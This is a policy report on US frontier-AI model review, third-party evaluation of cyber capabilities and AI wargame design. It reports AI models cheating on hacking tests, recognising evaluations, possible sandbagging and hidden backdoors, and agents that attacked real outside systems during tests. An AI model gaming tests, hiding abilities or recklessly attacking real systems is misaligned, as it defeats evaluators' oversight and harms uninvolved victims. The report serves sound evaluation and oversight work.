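In the third step, a company can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to the trusted partners. Press reports often shorten this to "30 days before release", which understates how early testers could get access. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered three days would still comply with the order.

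Section 3 also says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This does not remove powers officials have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company would probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

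### The framework that the White House kept private

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not release it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order requires the benchmark to be kept secret but has no provision on publishing the framework.

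Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about White House briefings on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, which developers do not publish for download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. The government is to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Several offices share the review. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to public release.

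The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. They could not take the text home, scan it or photograph it, and a month later they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Sources still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

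Companies that were not in the room knew even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry worries that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The government gave its fullest official explanation for the secrecy in response to a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. It sued on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government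 cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of presidential and legal advice. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The national security exemption covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The framework may contain classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. Hiding the threshold makes sense, because a developer could train a model to score just below it and an adversary could learn what the NSA can measure. Those reasons apply much less to the procedure. A company needs to know whom to call, who will see its model and what happens if an official leaks it, and publishing the answers would do little to help an attacker.

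In the list of withheld records, Bot Mutiny counts 28 messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received. Companies seem to submit customers and the government seems to approve some of them, which gives officials more influence than the order's references to collaboration imply. The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was approving early access before it had finished the rules.

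### What a nonprofit would need

Neither route was designed for an institute like FSI. CAISI's agreements are between companies and the government, and the trusted partners seem to be the companies' customers. The order does let agencies share their assessments of models with "researchers as appropriate", which might include an outside institute, but officials would decide whether sharing with one is appropriate.

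An institute needs staff with security clearances to work with secret information. In the United States, an employer or agency must sponsor a person's clearance for work that requires one. The clearance becomes inactive when the person leaves that work, and even an active clearance gives access only to the secrets needed for a particular task. Former intelligence officers who join an institute therefore do not automatically have access to secret information, though they bring experience and contacts.

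The organisation itself needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified material under a government contract. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the work requires access to secrets. Some of its senior managers must hold clearances too. The government grants the clearance to a legal entity, so if FSI is a division of CAIS, CAIS would have to qualify. An organisation known for public campaigning might find it harder to persuade a sponsor.

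To store or discuss secrets on its own premises, an institute would also need a government-approved secure space. The most sensitive intelligence requires a SCIF, a specially built room where visitors leave their phones outside. A room for reading secret documents isn't equipped to run frontier models, which need a great deal of computing power. Even the government may be short of suitable space. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a larger CAISI, calls for dedicated high-security computing facilities.

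FFRDCs have a large head start in getting this access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names four that already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It recommends that the Pentagon use such centres as third-party assessors under the order, partly because the NSA both sets and applies the threshold. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but far less than equipping a new nonprofit would.

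Nondisclosure terms are hard to write because the institute signs them with both the government and the company, and the two agreements can conflict. Suppose testers find that a model can reproduce a classified technique. Their agreement with the government forbids them to describe the technique to the company, and their agreement with the company may forbid them to tell the government about an unreleased model. Before the first test, the institute should settle who may be told about a serious danger, and how soon. It should also limit the company's right to review a report to removing trade secrets, since the company could use a broader right to block the report.

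Companies will ask how the institute protects their secrets, and not only from hackers. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, describes the order's protections as critical for those who worry about spreading information about their models, including through public disclosure requests. A private nonprofit has an advantage here because the Freedom of Information Act generally does not cover its files, although it does cover copies that the nonprofit gives to an agency. This also makes the nonprofit harder for the public to check. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could draw attackers, and a small institute with details from several companies would have the same problem and fewer people to deal with it.

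No public record shows that FSI has a facility clearance, a secure facility, a sponsoring agency or an agreement with any AI company for access to its models. FSI also hasn't published its nondisclosure terms or explained how it would protect a company's secrets. Many of its staff and fellows have held jobs that would normally require a clearance, and some may still have one, but FSI's announcements don't mention any. This is only weak evidence that FSI lacks these arrangements, since organisations often keep them quiet. Still, FSI advertised an "independent capability evaluation" of frontier models in its preview, Frontier Security Institute's *For AI Researchers*, and a company or agency considering that offer would need to know what access the evaluation would rely on.

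FSI could begin without any of this by testing public products on unclassified versions of real military and intelligence tasks, which many buyers would find useful. For secret work, it could lend experts to an FFRDC or rely on Scale AI, its planned testing partner, which already works for the Pentagon.

### How access fails

Access often comes too late because companies use their strongest models internally before release, so harm can occur before a review begins. In September, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, Axios reported that the government's framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. Testers need time to build tools and repeat attempts, and the company needs time to fix the problems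 they find.

Starting earlier also creates a risk that the tested version will differ from the released one. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular public ranking, where it came second. The version Meta had released ranked far lower. A model can also change for innocent reasons, such as further training. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was much better at taking over networks than the one it had tested a month earlier.

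The White House's request for nearly finished models reduces this mismatch but leaves less time to fix any problems found. It would be better to test twice, with a long test of an early version to find the main dangers and a short check of the final one. The company should identify each version precisely, and the institute should publish the dates on which it had access, so that readers can tell whether a favourable result applies to the product they are using.

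Finally, a company can stop cooperating. Section 3 of the order does not require any developer to take part, and a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay away. CAISI can at least offer companies things they want, such as classified expertise and a good relationship with the government. A nonprofit has less to bargain with. It could ask for a fixed term of access and the right to announce that a company had ended it early, which would make withdrawal embarrassing. Some companies would refuse, and a young institute with no other access to their models may feel it has to accept weaker terms.

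## Carrying out a third-party assessment

In a third-party assessment, someone other than the developer and the customer tests a model or its safeguards. Two competent teams with the same access can reach different conclusions because they chose different tasks, gave the model different amounts of time or counted success differently. An official who reads only the headline result won't see those choices.

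### The steps in order

Suppose the Energy Department wants to know whether to warn power companies before a new model goes on sale. An institute that took on the question would work roughly like this:

1. State the decision. The institute and the officials agree beforehand which results would justify a warning. Otherwise both can read an ambiguous result as support for what they already wanted.
2. Define the threat. "Can the model hack?" is too vague to test. A better question is whether three criminals with ordinary skills and $10,000 could use the model to take over a regional power company's office network within a month.
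3. Choose the tasks and a baseline. The tasks should resemble the stages of that attack. The baseline is a comparison score, either from people working without the model or from an older model whose effects are already familiar. Without one, nobody can say whether a score of 40% is alarming.
4. Fix the version. Testers record exactly which model they have and which safeguards are on.
5. Elicit. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability with tools, good instructions, time and repeated attempts.
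6. Contain the test, so that a model attacking an imaginary company cannot reach a real one. The barriers must be in place before the first attempt.
7. Score the attempts by rules written in advance, and read the records of at least some of them.
8. Estimate the uncertainty that comes from making a limited number of attempts on a limited number of tasks.
9. Let the developer check facts, such as the model's settings, without giving it a say over the conclusions.
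10. Report to the people making the decision, with the main limits next to the main result.

The threat in this example involves people using a model, whereas many published cyber tests have the model work alone. Those tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but a model that fails alone might still save a skilled criminal weeks of work. To measure that help, which testers call uplift, an institute needs a trial in which some people attempt the task with the model and others without it. NIST has drafted a guide to evaluating uplift and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

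### Eliciting and scoring

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. One common cause is a low limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually caps the computing power a model can use on a task, and it found that raising the cap changed both the models' measured ability and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier hacking tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones.

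Testers can always try one more tool or a larger budget, so elicitation has no natural end. They can use the definition of the threat to set a sensible minimum. If the imagined criminals have $10,000, officials learn little about what those criminals could do from a test that spends $50.

In many hacking tasks the model has to find a hidden string of text, but checking whether it did is not enough to score the task, because models sometimes cheat. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Chinese model also got some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security firm Irregular.

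It isn't obvious how to count runs in which a model succeeds in a way the testers didn't plan. An unplanned route through the target network may be good evidence of danger, because real attackers aren't limited to the routes testers expect, but finding the answer in the testers' own files shows nothing about a model's ability to attack a company. Someone has to read the records to tell the two apart, which takes a lot of work when there are hundreds of long runs. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow a model's work and check their interpretation against the record.

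### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model tries to take over a test network ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. Thirty failures lower the limit to about 10%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

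Rates well below those limits can still matter, because attackers can try again. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A ten-attempt test of the same model would record no successes about 60% of the time, so testers would probably report that the model had failed even though a persistent attacker would probably succeed.

Small samples can also exaggerate progress. Mythos Preview took over AISI's first simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. This result alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was stronger, though it probably was, because it also did better on a second network.

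Repeated attempts at a task show how reliably a model does that task, but little about how it performs on others. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios "at least once", so its score depended partly on how many tries it had at each. Thirteen scenarios is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all such attacks, the model might plausibly be able to complete anywhere from about 5% to 54% of those attacks.

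In its guidance on statistics, NIST argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for their results, which would force them to specify whether they are estimating performance on the tasks they tested or on a wider class of tasks. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is already precise. But testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the model succeeds, or as soon as the result looks reassuring, biases the estimate.

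### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's latest published evaluation of a Chinese model covers GLM-5.3, which the company Z.ai released on August 14, 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes it for download. CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. That assessment covered only cyber ability, so CAISI's 21-page report on the previous version, which also covers general ability and safeguards, is a better example to work through.

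Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on July 8. The evaluators ran GLM-5.2 and American models on the same tasks, using the older American models as the baseline. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put Z.ai about six months behind the American developers. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

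CAISI combined the results into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of one to one, so a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves about 91%. This scale can show several years of progress on one chart, even after older models have fallen far behind. NIST (2026) printed the chart with 95% confidence intervals, which is good practice. But the score depends on which tasks are included, and a different mix could change the apparent lag by months.

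Published estimates of China's lag may differ because they are based on different tasks. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of tests. AISI tested the same model and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks alone and found them similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI compared DeepSeek with publicly released American models, so the gap to the best models inside American companies was probably longer.

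CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards seemed stronger than those of other Chinese open-weight models, both against users trying to get past its refusals and against outsiders trying to take control of it while it worked for a user. But NIST notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. The finding therefore matters to businesses that offer GLM-5.2 to customers, but hardly at all to police worried about criminals running it themselves.

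Comparisons are harder to interpret when testers don't identify the baseline. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap is clearly large, but outsiders can't work out how many months behind Kimi K3 is without the American models' names and release dates.

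The GLM-5.2 report is also more restrained than the publicity for the September 2025 evaluation in which CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, dismissed the evaluation as a political attack presented as science.

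I think that criticism goes too far when applied to the measurements, since the announcement's tone cannot change a test score. It is stronger when applied to the conclusions. Weak safeguards in a few DeepSeek models are a reason to be careful with those models, but they don't show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous. The mandate to promote American AI also gives readers abroad a reason to suspect the choice of tests. CAISI's best answer to that suspicion is probably its later work, which found that a free Chinese model was only four months behind in hacking, an inconvenient result for an administration that had announced American dominance.

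Tests of GLM-5.3 by others also help. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so I would not put much weight on that comparison alone. But GLM-5.3 was also the strongest openly available model Irregular had tested, which fits CAISI's finding.

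### AISI's hardest simulated network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes as the institute's hardest test of this kind. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

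One decision the test could inform was OpenAI's own rating of Astra's cyber ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top level, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The company had already decided that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Zero Energy fits the second condition quite well, because AISI gave each model only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

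AISI compared the two Astra models with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and switched off the cyber safeguards on all three. The results in the table come from AISI, Zorz and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The last column applies the arithmetic for a run of failures to a run of successes.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Lowest true success rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
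|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | About 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | About 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The rate covers only completed runs. If GPT-6 Astra had one more run that broke off early, and AISI had counted it as a failure, the rate would have been 11 of 12. That would hardly change the conclusion here, but how abandoned runs are counted could decide a closer result.

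News reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and is the better guide to what an attacker should expect. Even at the median cost, the imaginary criminals with $10,000 could pay for 59 runs.

The result also depends heavily on the token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 50-million-token limit it used for its harder tasks in April, more than half of the runs would have failed.

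The test had a setup error, which AISI disclosed in its technical report. A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, so they skipped the opening stage of the attack. They might well have completed that stage too, but these runs didn't test it. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage. If so, its failures still support AISI's finding that the newer models are much stronger. AISI could test whether the models can complete the opening stage by fixing the router and running the test again. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in model use, which is very little compared with the five months of building.

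Zorz lists several other limits. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services and none of the old equipment found in most companies. A typical company's network could be easier or harder to attack, since old equipment gives attackers more openings but a larger network is harder to understand.

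The absence of security staff may be the most important of these. A real team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 52% on evasion tasks for GPT-6 Astra, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular therefore found almost no progress in evasion, the skill that Zero Energy tested least.

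Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's finding. The two teams may mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network lacked one of its usual protections and had a faulty router, and the teams may also have allowed different amounts of time. An official who read only one of the reports would get a misleadingly simple picture.

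AISI concluded that the results highlight a rapid advance in cyber ability since April 2026. They also support a Critical rating for both Astra models, though they would not be enough by themselves, given the router and the absence of defenders. OpenAI needed only to be unable to rule that level out, and the results are strong evidence that it could not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre drew a broader lesson and told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice doesn't need such strong evidence, because it is easy to follow and risky to ignore.

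Zero Energy is also now too easy to measure further improvement. A better model could not beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12, so AISI would have to compare time and cost or build a harder test. AISI expects to test models from other companies as well.

### Leaked tasks and models that recognise tests

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the test tasks or their solutions. Testers can check for this by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and seeing whether the model's score drops. They can also keep their tasks private, as long as no company whose model they test keeps a copy.

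In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that could help with third-party assessments. It is to provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scores would be much easier to trust if developers had never seen the data. However, outsiders can't check whether private tasks are fair or even correct. Two institutes could share their tasks with each other and publish a few retired ones.

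Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so at nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

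A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, which undermines a test of its conduct. It might also deliberately do worse on a test of ability, which testers call sandbagging. In 2025, AISI set up a game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify them. Testers therefore can't prove that a model is performing as well as it can. They can read its reasoning, look for suspicious gaps between easy and hard tasks, train it briefly on similar problems to see whether its score jumps, and report which of these checks they did.

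In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour and security properties could differ in ways ordinary evaluations might miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write weaker computer code only when the request mentions a particular agency. General coding tasks that don't mention the agency would not reveal this. Any developer's model could have such hidden behaviour, so an institute can report that its methods found none, but it cannot certify that none exists.

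### When a test reaches the real internet

An agent in a hacking test is told to attack, often with its safeguards turned off. If it gets out of the test environment, it may attack a real target.

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. In November, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said that staff at his company had made a similar error by not configuring the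 isolation controls for some tests. Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

A model may hide what it can do if it recognises that it is in a simulation, and may do real damage if it mistakes a real setting for a simulation.

AISI also had an incident, though it had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the time between the first action and the discovery matters more to the victims.

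AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming. AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their environments. These measures are sensible, and the monitoring probably matters most because it does not depend on someone having configured everything correctly.

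Restrictions on internet access also make elicitation harder. An attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an agent tested without the internet may look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. Testers can reduce this problem by putting copies of useful websites and software inside the test environment. If some doubt remains, I would accept a slightly worse measurement rather than a one-in-twelve chance of an attack on a stranger. The report can state which tools the model lacked.

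A small institute should probably not run this sort of test until it can watch the agents continuously and stop them within minutes. An outsider can gauge its readiness by asking who tries to reach the public internet from inside the test environment before each session, who is watching at three in the morning when a run has been going for 15 hours, and whom the institute would call if an agent reached a hospital's computer systems.

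### Testing whether a system is good enough for a mission

Military buyers mostly need to test whether a system is useful, and the test they use to decide whether to take it into service is called an acceptance test. The framework that FSI planned with Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, could have guided such tests. There was no public sign of the framework or any results by early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet judge its tasks or standards.

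An example shows what such a framework would have to settle. Suppose a fleet's intelligence staff want a model to read foreign shipping reports overnight and draft a summary by six each morning. The decision is whether to put the model into use. Good test tasks would use the reports from past nights for which analysts now know what the summary should have contained. The natural baseline is what the staff produced at the time.

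Several steps then change. Testers must leave the safeguards on, because a model that refuses to summarise a report about missiles would fail the fleet when it needed the summary. Ordinary watch officers should write the instructions, rather than expert testers who can coax out the best possible answer, and they should write them at the end of a long shift if that is when they will use the system. The scoring must also reflect consequences. Misspelling a ship's name is a nuisance, but missing a warship leaving port could be a disaster, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

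Proving reliability also takes many attempts. Nineteen successes in 20 do not show that the model is 95% reliable, because a much worse model could easily do as well. To be 95% confident that the model is at least 95% reliable, testers need 59 successes in a row, or 93 attempts if one fails. For 99% reliability, they need 299 successes in a row. Even 95% reliability would allow a bad summary about every three weeks, so it is not a high standard for this job.

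Those numbers hold only if the test nights resemble the nights when the model will be used. Fifty-nine quiet nights would be poor evidence about a crisis, when reports arrive faster, contradict each other and may include text planted by an enemy to mislead the model. The testers should include crisis nights and report those results separately. They should also test how easily officers notice the model's mistakes, because a staff that catches nearly all of them can safely use a less reliable system.

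The government has begun to move testing closer to purchasing. NIST records an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations at the buying stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. These evaluations may help agencies choose between products, but a general comparison cannot replace a test of one fleet's work. FSI's former officers are well placed to design that kind of test. When FSI publishes its framework, it will be most useful to check whether buyers must set the pass mark before they see the results.

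## Designing and running a wargame about frontier AI

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. An institute can run one before a real crisis to study human decisions that testing a model can't reveal. For example, a test can show that a model is able to take over a power company's network, but not whether its developer would warn the government, whether a minister would order the model switched off, or how long people would argue before acting. Many of the games about frontier AI are tabletop exercises, where players in assigned roles talk through a scenario in a few turns.

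A questionnaire would cost much less than a wargame, but an official filling one in can recommend both a show of force against China and close cooperation with it. Players in one of RAND's games found that they had to choose. Games also suit problems that nobody yet understands well enough to write good survey questions about. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. They expect the US government to form much of its AGI policy during crises because the effects are too uncertain for it to settle everything in advance, but officials can still use games to rehearse.

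### Teaching, exploring and testing a plan

Cyber wargames mostly serve either education or research, according to the national security website War on the Rocks. Research games that explore an unfamiliar problem need a different design from those that test an existing plan.

A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something, even if the organisers learn nothing. In 2026 the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University ran a crisis game mainly so that graduate students could try out theories from their classes under pressure. The organisers also wanted to see how a plausible enemy operation would fare against active resistance. One game can serve both aims, but students' decisions are poor evidence of what experienced commanders would do.

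In an exploratory game, the organisers don't yet know which issues matter, so they want players with varied backgrounds and plenty of time for discussion. A game that tests a plan needs the people who would carry it out, and someone whose job is to make it fail. The voluntary review of covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409 would be a good plan to test. Players could play a company, the NSA and a bank waiting for early access, and see whether they could finish the review within 30 days. An outside institute would struggle to run that game now, because the White House has kept the detailed procedure private.

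Some designers use "wargame" more strictly. The course notes *Wargaming for Security Analysis* reserve the word for exercises in which an adversary or competitor actively opposes the players, and treat the rest as simulations of coordination or crisis response. By that standard, many tabletop exercises about AI aren't wargames. The absence of an opponent matters more than the label, because a written scenario can't adapt when the players find a clever defence.

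### From the question to the report

The designers of a wargame should start with a question and build the scenario around it. An institute studying the theft of a frontier model might ask what the company would want to know before it told the government, and what officials would want to know before they told the president. The designers can answer that by watching people play, whereas "What would happen if someone stole a model?" is too broad. They also have to choose between exploring an open question and testing a hypothesis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Navy – Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017* describes a Naval War College game built on the hypothesis that whether a cyberattack becomes a national security incident depends on the damage, the target and the attacker.

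The designers then choose the roles and the people to fill them. The theft game needs at least the company's chief executive and head of security, the national security adviser, the NSA and the FBI. The main choice is between real officials and stand-ins. Officials know what their agencies may legally do and which colleagues they would call first, but they have little time and may defend their agency's usual position. Stand-ins are easier to find, but they have to guess how officials would act. RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency, a game about a cyberattack by AI agents, differed widely in their mix of players. One group had 11 players, all current or former government officials. Another had 12, of whom only one had worked in government and nine were junior analysts.

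The scenario should present one or two hard choices and leave out most other complications. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months ahead and asks players to assume that little else has changed, which keeps them from arguing about the distant future. Designers can use real or invented companies. Players will draw on what they know about a real company and any grudges they hold against it. With an invented company, officials can criticise its conduct without insulting a supplier, but players may make different assumptions about details the scenario leaves out.

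The designers then decide what each side knows. In open play, everyone sits together and hears everything. In closed play, each team gets its own briefing and decides what to pass on. The theft game needs closed play, at least at the start, because the designers want to see how long the two teams take to share what they know. The company might know that someone copied files, while the NSA knows that a foreign laboratory has suddenly acquired a strong model.

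Designers often hide the attack itself from players too. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, prepared an exercise for the country's AI summit in February 2025 and described it in *AI & Cyber* (2025). The facilitators' briefing, marked as not for players, described three phases: attackers prepared their position before the exercise began, opportunists struck during it, and a state-sponsored group followed.

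Where players are located affects what they learn from a wargame. In a NATO exercise that FDD (2026) describes, some participants joined from Poland and others remotely from their own countries. They had trouble coordinating across time zones, as they might in a real crisis. A game with everyone in one room would not have revealed that problem.

Organizers decide separately whether to classify the game. A classified game can use real intelligence about what an enemy can do, but it excludes most company staff. The Naval War College kept its 2017 game unclassified so it could invite business leaders from across the economy.

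The number and length of turns depend largely on whose time the institute needs. RAND's format takes two hours and requires no preparation, so senior people can attend and the team can repeat the game with many groups. The Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office spent a whole day on the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Longer games give players more chances to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. In the theft game, two turns might cover the first evening and the following afternoon.

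During a turn, the organisers can introduce new events, which designers call injects. For example, a newspaper reporter might ring the company halfway through the first evening and ask about the theft. The organisers can fix these events in advance, which makes runs comparable, or adjust them to what players do. The Naval War College team combined the two approaches. It wrote 33 cyberattacks for each of its two scenarios, put them in random order so that the sequence would not push players towards escalation, and delivered them in two waves. If the players' earlier decisions had made a later attack unlikely, the team dropped it.

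Adjudication, the process of deciding what follows from the players' moves, is the hardest part to design. Suppose the government team asks a foreign cloud provider to shut down the computers running the stolen model. There are three common ways to settle what happens:

- In free adjudication, an umpire uses his or her own judgement and might rule that the provider complies after six hours.
- In rule-bound adjudication, a table might give the request a 40% chance of success, and someone rolls dice.
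- In negotiated adjudication, the government team explains why the request should work, another team explains why it might fail, and the umpire rules on the arguments.

An umpire can handle ideas that the rules don't cover, but people disagree deeply about what AI can do, so a free ruling may reflect only one person's view. Rules can be inspected and apply equally to every group, but someone had to invent the 40% because nobody has a record of such requests. For a new subject like this, negotiated rulings with written reasons are probably the best compromise. Language models can also act as umpires, although Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no game using them should inform policy without an auditable case that the game is safe to rely on.

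Some tabletop exercises barely adjudicate players' decisions. In Robot Insurgency, RAND wrote the second turn beforehand, so every group receives the same bad news whatever it recommended in the first. This makes the groups easier to compare, but players never find out whether their plan would have worked.

Someone also has to record the reasons for each decision. RAND's notetakers write down the issues and missing capabilities that players mention or imply. The implied ones depend on the notetaker's interpretation, so it would be wise to have two people take notes separately. An audio recording would be more complete, but officials might speak less freely if they were being recorded.

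The debrief should start as soon as the game ends, while players remember what they were thinking. At the end of RAND's games, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first response. Sometimes the players also work backwards to identify what the government could have done before the crisis. Junior players may be reluctant to disagree aloud in front of a former cabinet secretary, so a short private questionnaire before the discussion would help.

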